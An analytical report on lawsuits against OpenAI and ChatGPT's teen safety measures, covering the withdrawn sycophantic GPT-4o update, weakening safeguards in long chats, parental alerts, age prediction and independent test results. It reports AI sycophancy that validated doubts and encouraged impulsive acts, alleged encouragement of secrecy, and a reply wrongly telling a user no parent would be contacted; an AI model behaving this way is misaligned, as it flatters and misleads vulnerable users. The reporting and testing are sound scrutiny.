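OpenAI admitted that an update to GPT-4o in spring 2025 validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April, which took about a day.

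According to the company, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release checks did not test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

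Adam died on 11 April, 13 days before OpenAI began releasing the update, so it cannot explain anything ChatGPT wrote to him. To show that GPT-4o was sycophantic, the lawyers quote in the complaint OpenAI's admission that the model "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". But the quotation comes from *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the withdrawn update, and concerns a version Adam never used.

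The family's claim therefore has to rest on the earlier design, where the evidence is more mixed. OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced. But it also acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the fact that a signal had held sycophancy in check implies that the model already tended toward it. Because OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release, it may have no good measurement of how the earlier versions behaved. The chat logs are probably better evidence of that than anything the company wrote about the update.

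OpenAI also admitted in the same account that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. In court, the company could cite this to argue that it did not foresee relationships like Adam's, while the family could cite it as evidence that OpenAI neglected a use it could see growing.

### The case in December 2026

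No jury has heard these allegations. On 3 February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raine case with 11 others from around California (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). In a coordinated proceeding, the cases remain separate, but one judge manages them together to avoid repeated work and conflicting rulings. Murphy halted all 12 cases until a coordination judge was assigned and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime.

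OpenAI supported the coordination and Adam's father opposed it. The order does not include his reasons, but he was probably concerned about delay, among other things, since his case was months older than the rest.

The group has grown since then. At a July hearing, plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of suits could rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Swift expects the litigation could last for years. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* shows that the families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco on 1 December. The court does not appear to have ruled on the merits of the Raine case or announced a trial date.

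### Later private suits

Seven of the coordinated cases were filed in November 2025. Four concern people who died: Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. In the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin are suing over harm to themselves. The plaintiffs' lawyers, who include the Tech Justice Law Project, describe GPT-4o's memory, human mannerisms and "heightened sycophancy" in almost the same words as the Raine complaint. The number of suits may show that many people had bad experiences, but because the legal teams overlap, their similar descriptions of the design do not independently confirm one another.

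Other suits concern harm to someone other than the user. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, was suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause a separate suit over the same deaths because of the state case. The judge refused in April 2026, Courthouse News reports. The ruling concerned which court should hear the dispute, not who was responsible for the deaths.

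OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the claims over the shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to apply to the Raine case, where the person in danger was the user himself and, by both sides' accounts, told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts.

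Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a different kind of claim, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures. They regard this as practising medicine without a licence.

In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), as the Project now calls itself, announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. He also said the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. The count shows that the theme recurred, but not who introduced it or how it affected Mathias.

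OpenAI gave a general reply to the coordinated and expected cases in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026). It asked people to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances, and promised to seek only information relevant to each case. The request is fair, though it applies to OpenAI's own filings too.

### The states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight states had coordinated their suits, shared the same outside lawyers and used long identical passages, but filed separately in their own courts.

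The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite its age ratings of 12+ and 13+, safeguards that users could easily bypass, and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Like the Raines, they describe sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways of making users dependent. Iowa adds a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which has little to do with teenagers' conversations.

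A state suing OpenAI over deceptive claims has to show that the company's statements to consumers were misleading. It generally does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The states could therefore win without resolving that question, which is central to the Raine case, and OpenAI's evidence about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts would be of little use against them. Its record of referrals might be more useful, as evidence that the safeguards it advertised existed.

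## ChatGPT's protections for teenagers and how they tested

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers, separate programs that check replies and block unsafe ones, sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

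OpenAI did not explain why long chats weaken the training. A likely reason is that a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so hundreds of earlier messages can make it more likely to continue in the same tone.

This matters most for daily users, because the people who talk to a chatbot longest probably include those who depend on it most. Starting a new chat may not help either, since the model can fail to account for a warning sign in the old one. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond properly when a user expressed suicidal intent in one chat and later opened another.

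### Parental controls and distress alerts

A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month, and the company introduced them that September. These settings link a parent's account to a teenager's, limit features and can send alerts. The parent needs a ChatGPT account, and Consumer Reports explains that either person can then invite the other by email.

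A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can reduce sensitive content, block access during set hours, and turn off voice, image generation or ChatGPT's memory of past chats. The teenager can end the link, but ChatGPT then notifies the parent, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*.

OpenAI's systems also check chats on a teenager's linked account for signs of danger and can alert the parent by email, text message or phone notification. At first these alerts covered suicide, self-harm and violence. They work only if the family has linked the parent's and teenager's accounts, the teenager uses the linked one, the software detects the danger and the parent sees the alert in time.

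Many families never get past linking the accounts. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, argues from experience with social media that parental controls do not help most families, because people don't understand or use them.

### Changes to ChatGPT's replies

In September 2025, OpenAI also began passing some conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but only when its software detected acute distress. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company believes these models apply safety guidelines more consistently.

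On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to recognise distress better, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional care. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing example answers, rating replies or advising.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, which gives:

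0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

The estimate covers users of all ages, and OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change it considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.1% of users really show such signs, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag about 720,000 people correctly and 400,000 wrongly, or 0.14% of users in total. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to find more real cases, but does not say how far it corrected its 0.15% estimate for them.

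OpenAI also tested the August and October versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August version gave the desired kind of reply in 77% of cases and the October version in 91%. Undesired replies fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 60%. OpenAI estimated a similar reduction, 65%, in real use.

Running the same test on two versions of a model is a reasonable way to find out whether it has improved on the tested cases. Hard cases are useful because a model that already passes every easy one can't improve on those. But OpenAI deliberately chose conversations likely to produce bad replies, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary chats. If it chose them because the earlier model had failed on them, some of the measured gain comes from that selection.

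OpenAI defined what counted as a desired reply, trained the model to give such replies and checked the result with automated grading. Clinicians provided some outside support, finding 52% fewer undesired replies about suicide and self-harm from the new model than from GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. However, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time when reviewing sensitive replies.

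None of these tests measured what happened to users afterwards, and OpenAI did not give separate results for teenagers. It reported more than 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations, an area where it had admitted a weakness in August. That is encouraging, but one long test conversation is quite different from months of daily use.

OpenAI later gave the model short summaries of safety-related context to address risks that emerge over time. The company reported a 39% improvement in safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases with GPT-5.5 Instant, again by its own measurement.

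### Age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would direct users it identified as under 18 to a version with stricter content rules, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it is rolling out new safety measures for ChatGPT users* reports. In January 2026 it said it would do this automatically with age prediction, software that estimates from a user's behaviour whether they are under 18. The software bases its estimate on how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses ChatGPT, what they talk about and what age they gave.

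If the software mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult can leave the restricted version by proving their age to an outside identity service. Mistaking a teenager for an adult is more dangerous, because the teenager misses the protections and may not know it. OpenAI told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that a prediction can take up to two weeks. Until then, the user gets some extra content protections, but weaker ones than teenagers normally receive.

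ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, combines many of these measures. It is a collection of settings, instructions and filters within ordinary ChatGPT, not a separate app or model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says it applies to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the software estimates to be under 18. Teenagers whose accounts aren't linked to a parent's get it too, but nobody receives alerts about them.

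The new version added study tools, more break reminders and alerts about eating disorders, although the alerts did not start until 10 September. Under updated rules, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI still allowed minors to have open-ended chats, which Character.AI had ended.

### A baseline from 2025

Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research organisation, led an early independent study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide. The journal *Psychiatric Services* published it on the same day as OpenAI's admission about long chats. McBain's team wrote 30 questions, and 13 clinicians rated on a five-level scale how risky it would be to answer each one directly. The team then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every question 100 times each and recorded whether each of the 9,000 replies answered directly.

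None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones. For questions in between, the chatbots did not reliably distinguish levels of risk and were about as likely to answer a high-risk question as a low-risk one.

McBain's team tested models that are now old, so the results provide a baseline but little evidence about ChatGPT in late 2026. The study also used single questions, which cannot show whether safeguards weaken over a long conversation. A chatbot can also refuse a dangerous question without helping the person who asked it.

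That November, Common Sense Media (2025) published tests it had run with a Stanford laboratory. It found that ChatGPT and three competitors had improved at handling explicit content about suicide and self-harm but still often failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people.

### Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media tried more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT, about half before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and half after it. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 7 October 2026, rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Its summary describes five failures:

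- Parents received no alerts from more than a dozen new linked accounts on which testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.
- In about a quarter of the cases where psychiatrists thought a reply should mention a hotline, a professional or a medical service, ChatGPT mentioned none of them.
- ChatGPT still talked like a friend, describing its preferences and inviting users to come back whenever they liked.
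- Teenagers could avoid Study mode, which is meant to guide them through homework without simply giving the answers.
- Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when testers said they were 13.

ChatGPT did better at refusing dangerous requests. It generally did not provide methods of self-harm, and it refused all explicit romantic or sexual role play. Clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound. The institute mainly criticized these replies for too seldom directing users to further help.

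Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts should get a crisis resource. Testers ran these on accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch.

| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
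| At least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six replies out of 201, and another run of the same prompts might reverse it. The hotline figure fell by about 20 replies, which is less likely to be due to chance. But OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teenage settings may not be the cause.

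Results for suicide and self-harm, the subject of these lawsuits, were better than the overall figure suggests, with 88% of replies offering at least one resource in both rounds. However, the share naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77% on these prompts, and from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression.

OpenAI told Fried that its larger-scale data showed ChatGPT displaying more hotline resources to under-18s during the same period. Both findings could be true, because more hotline messages overall do not mean that the right people are seeing them. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 test prompts about attention disorders, where the experts thought none was necessary.

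### The alerts that did not reach parents

To find out what triggers an alert, the testers created new free accounts and linked each to a parent's account before starting to chat. They played four fictional teenagers in crisis, for anywhere from less than five minutes to an hour. No alert arrived, although OpenAI's target is to send one within an hour.

OpenAI said the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, because newly linked accounts take about three hours to become ready for alerts. It has since mentioned this delay on its help pages. The delay explains some of the missing alerts. However, the Youth AI Safety Institute says some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours, though it does not say how many.

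Longer-running accounts did produce four alerts during the wider tests. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on the relevant topics, so alerts may have become faster. None showed when the worrying conversation had taken place.

The institute infers that alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of a single message. That may be right, but the accounts that produced alerts were also paid, while the new ones were free. A better test would use free and paid accounts with months of ordinary homework chats, then introduce a crisis for the first time.

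Parents are unlikely to know about any of these conditions. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who said that parents who trust the announcement will expect the chatbot to tell them if their child is in trouble. If the alert never comes, parents who rely on it may be watching less closely than parents who have no alerts.

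OpenAI also objected to the test of age prediction, which it says can take two weeks. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, so the software might have moved these accounts to the full protections given more time. Still, the test shows that a child can spend a week on an adult account without those protections, even after ChatGPT has acknowledged that the user is 13.

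The dispute over homework is partly about the purpose of Study Hours, which parents set. A teenager can leave Study Hours by deleting a short tag from a message, and OpenAI says it allowed this intentionally.

### OpenAI's first report on teenage use

OpenAI published its first figures on teenage use the day the test results came out. According to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, fewer than 2% of teenagers use the chatbot for more than three hours straight. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user paused or ended the chat within five minutes.

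An average of under 15 minutes suggests that most teenagers use ChatGPT lightly, but the lawsuits concern unusually heavy users such as Adam Raine, who allegedly used it for 3.7 hours a day. Even 1% of teenage users would be 10,000 people per million.

The figure on reminders is hard to interpret without a comparison, because many of those chats would have ended within five minutes anyway. Reminders also seem to depend on the length of a single chat. Common Sense Media's testers saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, and none during three-hour sessions that they split across several chats. So a teenager who opens a new chat every half hour could talk all evening without seeing one.

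### Privacy, and teenagers with no safe adult

Better alerts would require OpenAI to reveal more about private conversations. In August 2025 the company said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month it said its plans for under-18s could involve law enforcement in rare cases of acute distress. OpenAI also limits the information in its alerts to parents, but Common Sense Media wants them to include the time and more detail about the conversation.

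A teenager who expects ChatGPT to inform a parent may stop confiding in it, or move to an unlinked account or another chatbot. That is a real loss if ChatGPT would have persuaded them to seek help, but less of one if it was encouraging them to keep their distress secret, as the Raines allege. Teenagers should at least know when ChatGPT may alert a parent, but in one test on a linked account with alerts turned on, it told the user that it would not contact their parents.

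Age prediction has its own privacy drawback, since it uses everyone's habits and conversation topics to identify minors. Adults it mistakes for minors may then have to give identity information to another company. Asking users their age would collect less data, but a child can easily lie.

Some teenagers are in danger from the parent linked to their account. One of the four fictional users in the alert test was a girl who lived with an abusive father, and the institute still counted the missing alert as a failure. An alert might have helped a real girl in her position, but it could also have led to punishment or violence.

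The institute recommends that OpenAI either require every teenager to link to a parent or give those who haven't another way to get help. The first option would exclude teenagers who cannot safely ask a parent, so the second seems better for them. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was considering letting teenagers choose a trusted emergency contact, with parental oversight. For a child with an abusive parent, the contact would have to be someone that parent could not veto, such as a relative, a school counsellor or a trained crisis worker.
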